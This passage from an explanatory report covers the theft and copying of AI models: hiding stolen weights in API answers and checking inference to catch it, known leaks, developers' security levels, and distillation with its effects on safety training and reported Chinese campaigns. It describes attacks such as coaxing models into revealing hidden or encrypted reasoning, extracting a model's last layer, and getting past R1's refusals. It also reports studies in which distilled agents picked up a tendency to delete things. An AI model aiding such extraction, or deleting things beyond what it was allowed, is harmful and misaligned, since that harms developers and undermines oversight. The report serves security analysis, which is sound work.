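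A simple limit on outgoing data cannot protect a popular service, because any limit high enough for its users would also let a thief send out the model's weights. The researchers assumed about 100 million daily users. If each received ten pages of text, the servers would send out about 3 terabytes a day, nearly the size of the whole uncompressed model.

The study's least certain input is the daily chance of getting caught, which it sets at 0.1 percent. At that rate, a thief who receives text and images would succeed almost 90 percent of the time even without compression. If the developer had a 5 percent chance of noticing each day, the same thief would almost always fail without compression but would still succeed about 83 percent of the time with it. Compression therefore helps most against a watchful developer. The study also assumes that the risk of detection does not rise when the thief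 is more active, though running 200,000 fake accounts might well attract attention.

Brown and colleagues tried three defences. Training a model so that its weights were harder to compress made compression only 3 to 10 percent less efficient. Regularly rearranging the weights, so that stolen pieces would not fit together, failed because a thief could undo the changes. The third defence, a hidden watermark in the weights that records where and when a copy was made, added almost no overhead and survived a small amount of further training, but the researchers did not test it against attempts to remove it.

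A watermark does not prevent theft, and the owner can read it only by examining the suspect weights. It would therefore be useful if a rival published a model built on a stolen one, but not if an intelligence service ran the stolen model in private.

### Checking answers for hidden data

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to catch the kind of thief that Brown and colleagues imagined. One of its authors works at Anthropic.

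The method relies on how language models choose words. At each step the model calculates how likely every possible next token is, and the computer picks one using a random number generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer reruns the same model with the same question and seed, the answer should be almost exactly the same. An answer that carries hidden data has to differ somewhere from the rerun's answer.

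In the proposed system, the developer logs every question, answer and seed. An isolated server then recomputes a random sample of the answers and flags tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because the server can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. The check also finds ordinary faults in the service, which gives the developer another reason to use it.

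Even answers that carry no stolen data do not always match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how busy they are. A careful thief can hide data in these differences. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the researchers found that less than 0.5 percent of the outgoing information could carry stolen data undetected. If a service sends out about a terabyte a day, that limit would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. By then, the developer might have found the intruder or replaced the model.

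The paper gives two different false alarm rates for this result, below 1 percent in the abstract and 0.01 percent in the introduction. A million checks would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second. A security team could hardly investigate 10,000.

The protection also assumes that the thief cannot tamper with the logs or the checking server, predict which answers the server will check, or carry away the disks, and that data cannot leave the building any other way. Compression would cancel much of the gain. If the thief first made the model 14 times smaller, as Brown and colleagues did with their smallest model, the theft would take about two weeks instead of 200 days. That is still much better than a few hours, because two weeks gives a developer a fair chance of noticing an intruder.

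### Known leaks and undiscovered thefts

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by an international group of experts, states that there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Google later reported that extortion gangs had stolen models, but it named no frontier developer among the victims.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. In early 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted the weights online. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's network, because both companies had given weights to outsiders and depended on them to prevent leaks. Neither leak has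 a known link to a Chinese company or state service.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has occurred. The owner of a stolen model still has the original, so they may not notice the theft. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. A developer that discovered a theft might also keep it quiet, for the same commercial reasons that it might not disclose a spy.

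If a successful theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, someone who initially put the probability of a theft at 50 percent should lower it only to about 47 percent after hearing of no such theft.

A lack of public reports is better evidence against some kinds of theft than others. If a Chinese company sold access to a stolen model, or published it under another name, outsiders could compare its answers with the original's, and the owner could look for a watermark. Outsiders would have no answers to compare if an intelligence service used a stolen model only for its own hacking or analysis.

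### How secure the leading developers are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper about the ratings, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. News accounts do not identify the assessors or describe their methods.

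Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on the record that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as Mehta (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. She said this was well below what a company needs against a highly capable state such as China. Rosen works for a think tank that studies AI policy and wants the government to be more involved.

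The best evidence on Anthropic is its own risk report of August 2026, in which, according to Mehta, the company acknowledged that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness to its customers, although the admission also supports its argument that it needs the government's help.

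These accounts are broadly consistent. *Security*, a talk given after RAND's study came out, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that none of this was public, so the estimate was an informed guess.

If the ratings are correct, both companies can probably stop ordinary criminals but could lose their weights to a state service that made a serious effort. A company slightly below SL3 may also be vulnerable to an employee like Linwei Ding, because SL3 is the level that should stop insiders.

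Anthropic replied that defending against state-backed attackers required more investment and cooperation between government and industry, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). *חשש בארה"ב*, from the Israeli news site ynet, reports that a spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and restricted its developers' computers. OpenAI told the Financial Times that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. In these reports, neither company disputes the rating. ynet also notes that the report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have stolen either company's models.

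The report came out two days after the US National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies threatened widely used encryption. A foreign government that obtained those discoveries, by theft or through its own research, could in theory read large amounts of sensitive Western data, according to 世界新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*. American officials said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. But if a model made such a discovery, someone who stole its weights might be able to repeat it.

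### What stronger security would cost

RAND does not estimate the cost of SL4 or SL5, but its staffing figures indicate part of it. At SL3 a developer should have at least two dozen security staff, or 5 percent of its workforce if that is more. At SL4 it needs about 100, including at least ten with practical experience of state-level hacking. Assuming, only for illustration, that each cost $500,000 a year, the team would cost $50 million a year. That is less than the estimated cost of training GPT-4, so a leading developer can afford it. Special hardware, separate buildings and guards would add to the cost.

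The larger burden would probably be lost research time. RAND warns that much of the software researchers use to debug models and study how they work needs full access to the weights, and so would break the rules even at SL3. Researchers would have to rewrite these tools or work in a locked room without a network connection. This would also slow safety research, since examining a model's inner workings is one way to check whether it is safe.

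At SL4, every change to the software that handles the weights would have to wait about a day so that several people could review it. Staff could not bring phones near the machines. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail the security review because it depends on so much outside code, so the developer would have to secure it or write its own. RAND also suspects that standard cloud services could not meet the requirements, which is a serious problem for companies that rent much of their compute. The security team could veto products and network changes, even when this cost the company sales.

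At SL5, the weights would stay on a network isolated from the outside world, except when the model was serving customers. For serving customers, RAND suggests sealed devices that can run and adapt a model but cannot output its weights. No such device existed for AI models when the study appeared. The SL5 Task Force is now building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt, according to *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

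Algorithmic secrets need even stricter rules because they can leak in a conversation. For the highest level of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions, on-site living quarters and a ban on remote work. A developer could reasonably aim to protect its weights at SL4 and accept a lower level for its algorithmic secrets.

Some security preparations take years, so a developer that waits until its models are clearly dangerous will be too late to protect them. But according to 世界新聞網, Rosen said that tighter security would slow the work of improving models, make a company less competitive and have a real economic cost. A company that tightens security alone may fall behind its competitors, and it would bear all of the cost while much of the benefit would go to the country as a whole.

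The main argument for making stronger security compulsory is that a rule covering every American frontier developer would stop them from gaining an advantage over one another by neglecting security. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser whom RAND thanks for contributing to its study, told the Financial Times that the developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Such a rule would not slow down Chinese developers, who publish the weights of many of their best models and have no need to guard those.

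RAND expects that developers will need help from national security agencies to reach SL5, and Rosen argues that they need access to classified threat assessments. An ordinary company cannot find out for itself which foreign services are targeting it or what methods they have developed in secret.

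## How a model's abilities can be copied through its answers

A company can use distillation to acquire some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. It gets less than it would by stealing the weights, because the student model has its own architecture and weights and usually performs worse than the teacher model.

Most distillation is ordinary engineering. Developers use it to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. Google did this for Gemma 3, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), and CNAS notes that the image company Black Forest Labs turned its best image generator into smaller open-weight versions. Researchers also use other people's models as teachers. Olmo 3, an open model that Nathan Lambert worked on, learned partly this way. His Interconnects article, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, calls training on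 text written by models arguably the most useful everyday method for improving a model. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, says that Zyphra prefers this method to hiring human experts, who are slower and cost far more.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

*Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) gave the technique its name, distillation. A network that sorts pictures gives every possible label a score and turns the scores into probabilities. In the paper's example, a network shown a picture of a BMW gives a very small probability to "garbage truck" and a much smaller one to "carrot". Both labels are wrong, but the ratio between their probabilities holds information about which things look alike, and a student network can learn from it.

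The teacher's probabilities come from this formula:

probability of an option = e^(its score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all options

T is the "temperature", normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, so that the small ones have more influence on the student. The student then trains to reduce this error:

error = − the sum over all options of (teacher's probability × logarithm of student's probability)

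The error is smallest when the student gives every option the same probability as the teacher.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 mistakes on the test and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. After they corrected a single setting, it still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

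### Training on the teacher's text

Outside customers usually cannot train a model to match a commercial language model's probabilities, because the service returns the words the model chose but not its probability for every alternative. Different model families also divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities do not correspond one to one (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026, *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*).

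Customers can still collect the teacher's text and train a student to predict it. If they know the correct answers, they can first throw out the examples that the teacher got wrong. The error then becomes:

error = − the sum over all tokens in the text of the logarithm of (student's probability for the token the teacher wrote)

Suppose that a teacher has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is". The probabilities here are invented.

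| Next word | Teacher's probability | The same at temperature 2 | What the text shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | 73% | This word |
| Sydney | 9.9% | 24% | Nothing |
| Banana | 0.1% | 2% | Nothing |

A student model trained on the probabilities learns that Sydney is a more plausible wrong answer than "banana", which it can't learn from this example if it sees only the text "Canberra". A customer could estimate the missing probabilities by asking the question repeatedly, but would need thousands of answers to see "banana" even a few times, and would have to repeat this for every word. In practice, customers compensate by using more examples.

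### The parameters that an API once revealed

A few years ago, several AI services still let customers see and adjust the probabilities of the most likely next words through an API, the connection that a customer's software uses to query a model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this was enough to work out the model's last layer, which converts its internal calculations into a score for each word. They recovered that layer from two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

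The researchers had OpenAI's approval for the experiment and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One layer is a small part of a model and cannot produce answers by itself, but it reveals the model's width, which is a clue to its overall size. There is no sign that anyone has recovered a whole commercial language model this way.

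### Four uses in training

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate a smaller number of very good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts difficult problems itself, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. CNAS lists four ways another company's model can help with training.

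| Use | What the teacher supplies | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | New tasks, scenarios and solutions | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Chain of thought | Step-by-step reasoning | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Data cleaning | Decisions about which existing examples to remove or correct | Pre-training and fine-tuning |
| Grading | Marks for the student's own attempts | Reinforcement learning |

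CNAS lists these as methods of adversarial distillation, but developers also use their own models for the same purposes. Data cleaning is probably the hardest to detect afterwards, because the student model may never train on any text the teacher model generated.

Analysts disagree most about grading. A simple program can check the answer to a sum, but CNAS argues that it takes a very capable grader to judge whether a model has correctly translated an entire software project into another programming language, so access to a leading American model would help. Lambert replies in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that such graders work unevenly and would not add much, and that the strongest models cost too much to use as graders at that scale. He thinks distillation matters most in fine-tuning, especially when a developer moves into a subject where its model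 is weak and needs a first set of good examples.

Reinforcement learning also limits how much work a developer can hand to someone else's model. Lambert points out in Interconnects that most of the computing goes into generating attempts, which have to come from the model being trained. The developer therefore still needs its own chips for this stage.

### Why reasoning text is worth more than answers

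The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, which gives the student model a target but does not show how to reach it. The chain of thought before the answer may run to thousands of tokens, and the student trains on all of them.

One defence against distillation gives a rough idea of how much more a student model learns from a teacher's reasoning than from bare answers. Its designers rewrote the teacher's reasoning on school maths problems before a small student trained on it, and the student's score fell from 57.7 to 8.6 percent. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) examined the published data and found that the rewriting had cut the median text from 240 words to two. If that data produced the reported scores, the student was learning from little more than bare answers. Some of the drop may come from habit, because a student trained on two-word answers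 probably stops working through problems step by step.

Many American developers now hide the full chain of thought or show only a summary. Google's Gemini used to display its reasoning, and Lambert thinks Google probably stopped this for fear of distillation. Hiding the reasoning reduces the problem but does not remove it. Allouah and colleagues trained student models on the summaries that commercial models display, and the students still gained some ability. CNAS adds that users can sometimes trick a model into revealing the hidden text.

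### Measured gains

The best public measurements of distillation come from DeepSeek, which distilled its own model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company generated 800,000 examples with R1, its reasoning model, and used them to fine-tune six open-weight "student" models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. It did not use reinforcement learning on the students. The table gives the Qwen students' scores in percent. AIME is a maths competition for American school pupils, MATH-500 is a set of easier maths problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

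| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without a teacher, 32 billion | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 |

The last row shows a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. The distilled model of the same size beat it by almost 26 points on AIME and needed far less computing, not counting the computing used to make R1. On the easier maths problems, the difference was under three points.

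Reinforcement learning worked much better on DeepSeek's own 671-billion-parameter base model, raising its AIME score from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without examples from a teacher model. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers to estimate how much compute distillation saves. Without distillation, a developer would need several times more pre-training compute to match these models' scores on GPQA Diamond, and several orders of magnitude more to match their scores on MATH. The large gap between the two estimates suggests that neither applies to the models' abilities as a whole.

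Epoch AI "weakly" guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad abilities by several times, which would narrow a tenfold compute disadvantage but not close it. It bases this guess on two pieces of evidence. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so distillation alone accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time.

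Epoch AI calls its own evidence patchy, and it is wrong to say that the R1 students learned from the teacher's full probabilities. DeepSeek describes fine-tuning them on generated samples, and Hugging Face also says they trained on text. This makes the result more relevant to outside customers, who can get only text. But R1 showed its whole chain of thought, which the leading American models do not, so their customers should expect smaller gains.

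### Where distillation falls short

**The student model needs to be capable already.** *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long reasoning or larger teachers. They did better with shorter, simpler examples. Lambert reports a related problem with larger models. Teams building open models have struggled to use the strongest available teacher, and a smaller, unexpected one often works better.

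**Distillation can make a good student model worse.** Kajitsuka and colleagues reused the data from Li's study and added the missing comparison with students' scores before distillation. They tested Qwen students of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on five sets of maths problems, and in most cases the students had scored higher before distillation. They suggest that recent models have already learned this kind of maths, so further training on another model's reasoning may disrupt their existing abilities more than it improves them.

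They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 points on average. Distillation consistently helped on 10 or 11 of these, depending on which teachers they compared. When one teacher was much better than another, its students were at least as good as the other's, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more examples. Most of these results come from single training runs and small tests, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one score. The pattern fits DeepSeek's results, because R1 could do things that its students could not.

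**A student model tends to inherit its teacher's gaps.** *PROOF-Gen* (2026) studied tasks that require a model to use software tools. The teacher, GPT-4o, failed 473 of 834 attempts, often at a single decision. Students trained on the usable parts of those attempts improved their rate of correct tool calls by 25 percentage points, but did not complete more tasks. Their training examples never went past the point where the teacher failed.

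Discarding wrong answers removes many of the teacher's errors from the training data, but the student still needs a different teacher or reinforcement learning to learn solutions to problems the teacher could not solve. The student can even overtake its teacher with enough further training. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus within the company.

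**Skills and facts can transfer separately.** *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) studied a method in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities correct them. A student with 4 billion parameters learned to follow a chain of look-ups perfectly, but looked up the wrong numbers, such as 0135 instead of 8135. When it trained to match the teacher's own demonstrations, it learned the numbers. The study tested one small model on artificial tasks, but the result is consistent with Epoch AI's observation that OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

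**Rivals can't copy a model this way until they can get its answers.** Developers use some of their best models only internally, partly to generate training data, and they could restrict others to selected customers. Even after a public release, a rival needs time to collect answers, filter them and train its own model on them. For example, Lambert judges that Anthropic's Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train Moonshot's Kimi K3.

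### Why nobody knows its share in a commercial model

Even if everything Anthropic and OpenAI allege about Chinese developers is true, it does not show how much the resulting models improved.

Measuring this would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without, and keeping everything else the same. CNAS, which wants the US government to act against distillation, acknowledges that outsiders do not have the Chinese developer's base model, its own training data or the distilled answers, which are spread across several American services. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Small experiments are affordable, but their results may not apply to a large model that goes through months of further training.

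According to CNAS, Chinese models come closer to American ones on tests of science and programming than on abstract puzzles. Distillation could explain this, because a developer can easily collect worked solutions in those subjects. But a developer with limited compute might also concentrate on the abilities that customers pay for, so the test scores do not establish whether distillation took place.

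A model's style is a little more informative. Some Chinese models have produced replies identifying themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text. Other researchers compare the words that models overuse to guess which model was trained on another's text. Epoch AI is unsure how far to trust this method, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on DeepSeek's data. Such traces show at most that one model's text was in another's training data, and give little indication of how much it helped.

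A model's answers can also end up in another model's training data by accident. DeepSeek says it trained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This explanation clearly serves DeepSeek's interests, but it is plausible because people post many such answers online.

CNAS therefore relies on the companies' behaviour, arguing that their efforts would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation did not benefit them. That is a good reason to think the companies expect some benefit, but much weaker evidence of its size, since buying answers costs little compared with training a model. Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in these companies' results and thinks it is becoming less important as developers spend more on reinforcement learning. His view is an experienced practitioner's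 judgement, and he has no measurement of a commercial model either.

### What happens to safety training

A company that wants a better programming model asks the teacher model about programming. The answers it collects therefore contain few refusals of dangerous requests, so the student model has few examples from which to learn to refuse them.

Distillation can also weaken a student model's existing refusals. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained student models from several families on harmless tasks. They became more useful but also more likely to answer harmful requests. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiments changed only a small set of added parameters and automated judges decided which answers were harmful.

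In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) trained a student model on 25,000 harmless answers from a medical model. The student then gave unsafe responses to 86 percent of 50 dangerous requests, up from 46 percent before the training. The medical model itself gave unsafe responses to 66 percent, so the study provides little evidence about what happens when the model being copied reliably refuses such requests.

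In *DART* (2026), a student model learned its teacher's reasoning but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. The paper proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that distillation may pass on only what the teacher's text states explicitly.

Some unwanted behaviors do transfer from teacher to student. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested this with AI agents whose teachers were prone to deleting things. Students with 8 billion parameters chose deletion 35.5 percent of the time on average, up from 1.2 percent before distillation. At 32 billion parameters, the rate rose from 6.6 to 22.8 percent. Results varied widely across repeated runs of the 8-billion-parameter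 experiment, from 8.8 to 59.8 percent, and it is unclear whether the effect would be as strong in a student built on another company's base model.

Developers can also distil safety behaviour on purpose. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused almost every request, including harmless ones, but the students learned its safety behaviour without becoming overcautious. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger or more capable teachers did not always produce safer students.

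A student model cannot inherit the filters that a company runs around the teacher model. In DeepSeek's own tests, when testers used known tricks to get around R1's refusals, it gave unsafe answers 86 percent of the time without the company's filter and 4 percent with it. DeepSeek's published safety tests covered R1 but not its six student models.

Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* warns that Chinese military and public security bodies use models built partly by distillation, which may lack the original models' guardrails. This loss is not certain, because most of these experiments tested student models straight after distillation, and a commercial developer can add its own safety training. DeepSeek used 106,000 labelled examples to train the system that scored R1's answers for safety. A distilled model's safety therefore depends largely on what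 its developer does after distillation, and a military user may want a model that refuses very little.

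## The distillation campaigns reported since 2024

American developers have accused Chinese developers of adversarial distillation since January 2025, and in September 2026 three US agencies named six Chinese companies. Most of the evidence comes from account logs that the American companies, which compete with the Chinese ones, have not published. A smaller part comes from papers and patents in which Chinese researchers describe using American models.

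### From suspicion to named companies

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of roughly $6 million, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI suspected that R1 had gained part of this ability from OpenAI's own models. Nathan Lambert recounts in Interconnects that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking its API into releasing chains of thought that were normally hidden. OpenAI published no evidence at the time.

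DeepSeek has denied intentionally training V3, the model on which it built R1, on text generated by OpenAI's models, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek*. During peer review of the R1 paper, the company's researchers also denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

In a memo to Congress on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using "obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked some of the accounts to DeepSeek employees and also complained about Chinese university laboratories. Google reported the same month that someone had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to draw out its reasoning. Toner (2026), in testimony to a Senate committee, groups all three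 companies' reports as accounts of attacks by Chinese firms, but Google blamed unnamed companies and researchers around the world.

Later that month Anthropic published a much more detailed report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in each attribution, based on internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It noticed MiniMax's campaign before the company released the model it was training, and compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans.

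The three companies wanted different things from Claude. DeepSeek asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, to grade answers against a marking scheme, and to rewrite replies to politically sensitive questions so that they would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot concentrated on programming, data analysis, images and operating a computer. MiniMax focused mainly on programming and using software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Legitimate customers often switch quickly too, so the speed alone is weak evidence of distillation.

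Individual requests looked harmless. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which any business might do. Tens of thousands of variations on that request, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, revealed the campaign. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks.

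Anthropic can see who is asking and what they ask, so it is well placed to judge whether a campaign took place, but it cannot see what a customer does with the answers. It also used the report to argue for export controls on chips. Lambert adds that providers' terms have banned training rival models on their answers for years, and that academics and small developers in the United States used to worry about this too. He knows of no action against any of the smaller ones.

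### How much text each company collected

Anthropic counted exchanges (a request and its answer), not tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax only. The table below uses the same assumption for each company, and its last column compares the results with the estimated 6.4 billion tokens of the DeepSeek-R1 set.

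| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Estimated tokens | Multiple of the R1 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 0.9% | 1.5 to 3.8 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 20.5% | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 78.5% | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 |

The three companies collected widely different amounts, so an equal split, which gives each 8 to 21 times the R1 set, is misleading. DeepSeek, the best known of the three in the United States and the first on Anthropic's list, collected less than one R1 set. Lambert expected this to have a negligible effect on its next model, V4, and guessed that a small team had collected the data without most of the company knowing. However, Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service. OpenAI has complained about DeepSeek for longer but has published no comparable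 count.

The estimates depend almost entirely on the length of an exchange. If the R1 set consists of the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek describes, each has about 8,000 tokens, so 10,000 is plausible for an answer that includes long reasoning. Programming sessions can run much longer, but much of the text is code and files that the customer sent. The US agencies later wrote of "billions of tokens" across "millions of exchanges" for all six companies, which fits thousands of tokens per exchange better than tens of thousands. This is weak evidence, since "billions" can also mean hundreds of billions.

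At 1,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax would have collected about two R1 sets, Moonshot half of one and DeepSeek about 2 percent of one.

MiniMax's volume could therefore have made a real difference to its training, and Moonshot's probably could too. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune its open model Olmo 3, and he considers ten times that amount reasonable. But volume is a crude measure, because the developer still has to turn raw answers into useful training data.

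### From the developer to the buyer

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but buyers in China can still reach it through intermediaries. Large cloud providers sell access to other companies' models alongside their own services. Aggregators offer many developers' models through a single account. Transfer stations are grey-market services that resell access to foreign models and hide the user's identity. A request may pass through one or more of these intermediaries, and what each party can see depends partly on its contracts.

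| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every request on its own service, with the account, payment details and internet address | The person behind an intermediary's account |
| Cloud provider | Its customer's identity, payments and volume of use | Similar activity on other clouds |
| Aggregator | Its customers' accounts and their use of several developers' models | Who stands behind a customer that is itself a reseller |
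| Transfer station | Each buyer's payments, requests and answers | What the buyer does with the answers |
| Buyer | The answers | Whether the promised model really wrote them |

A transfer station needs a steady supply of accounts, because developers keep closing them. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Lawfare reports that when other ways of passing an identity check fail, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to complete it in person.

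Most of a station's customers may not be involved in distillation. They include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, who pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. One likely reason for the discount is that operators buy premium subscriptions, which allow heavy use for a fixed fee, and share them among many people.

The regional ban makes access harder for a distiller, but it also sends ordinary Chinese users to the same grey market, where their requests help to hide the distiller's. The station can also keep copies of every conversation. If it sold them to an AI developer, the developer would get training data without sending any suspicious requests, so a system that looks for unusual questions would not detect this.

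### Moonshot and the hidden reasoning

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the company claimed K3 matched leading American models such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That month Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Moonshot denied that K3 was a product of distillation.

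OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models. OpenAI later reported that people associated with Moonshot were at the core of a campaign that same month to extract its models' hidden reasoning. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI sends this reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request so that the model can continue from where it stopped. The operators tried to get a model in a different conversation to write out the contents of the block, which the model can read but the customer cannot.

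The operators did not break the encryption itself. OpenAI counted 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, most of them on 24 and 25 July, and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It did not know whether all the operators were connected, and did not say how many requests succeeded. Even if every request had yielded 25,000 tokens, the total would have been 400 million, about 6 percent of the R1 set. The campaign was small and may have been a test of the method.

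In early July, independent researchers found the same kind of weakness in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer reproduce the attack. Their experiment supports OpenAI's description of the method but not its attribution to Moonshot.

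In its September report on misuse, Anthropic accused Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude within ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. One request came from someone linked to the Chinese army who wanted surveillance footage analysed, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

### The advisory of 8 September 2026

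The National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory (AA26-251A) on distillation by companies based in China. WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) summarises it for water utilities. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of the individual accusations, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* supplies some of the dates. All the entries in the table are allegations.

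| Company | Period | American models it allegedly used | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
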